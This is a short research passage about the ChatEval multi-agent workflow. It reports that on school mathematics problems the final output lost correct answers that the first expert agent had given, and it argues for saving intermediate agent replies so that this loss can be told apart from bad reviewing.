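ChatEval's records show how a workflow can lose a correct answer before its final output. In one run on school mathematics, Fu and colleagues could read the first expert's answer on 371 problems. The final output was wrong on 36 problems that the expert had answered correctly, and right on six that the expert had answered incorrectly. In at least one case, the right answer appeared in the agents' replies but not in the final output. If an experiment saves only the final text, researchers can't distinguish this kind of loss from bad reviewing.
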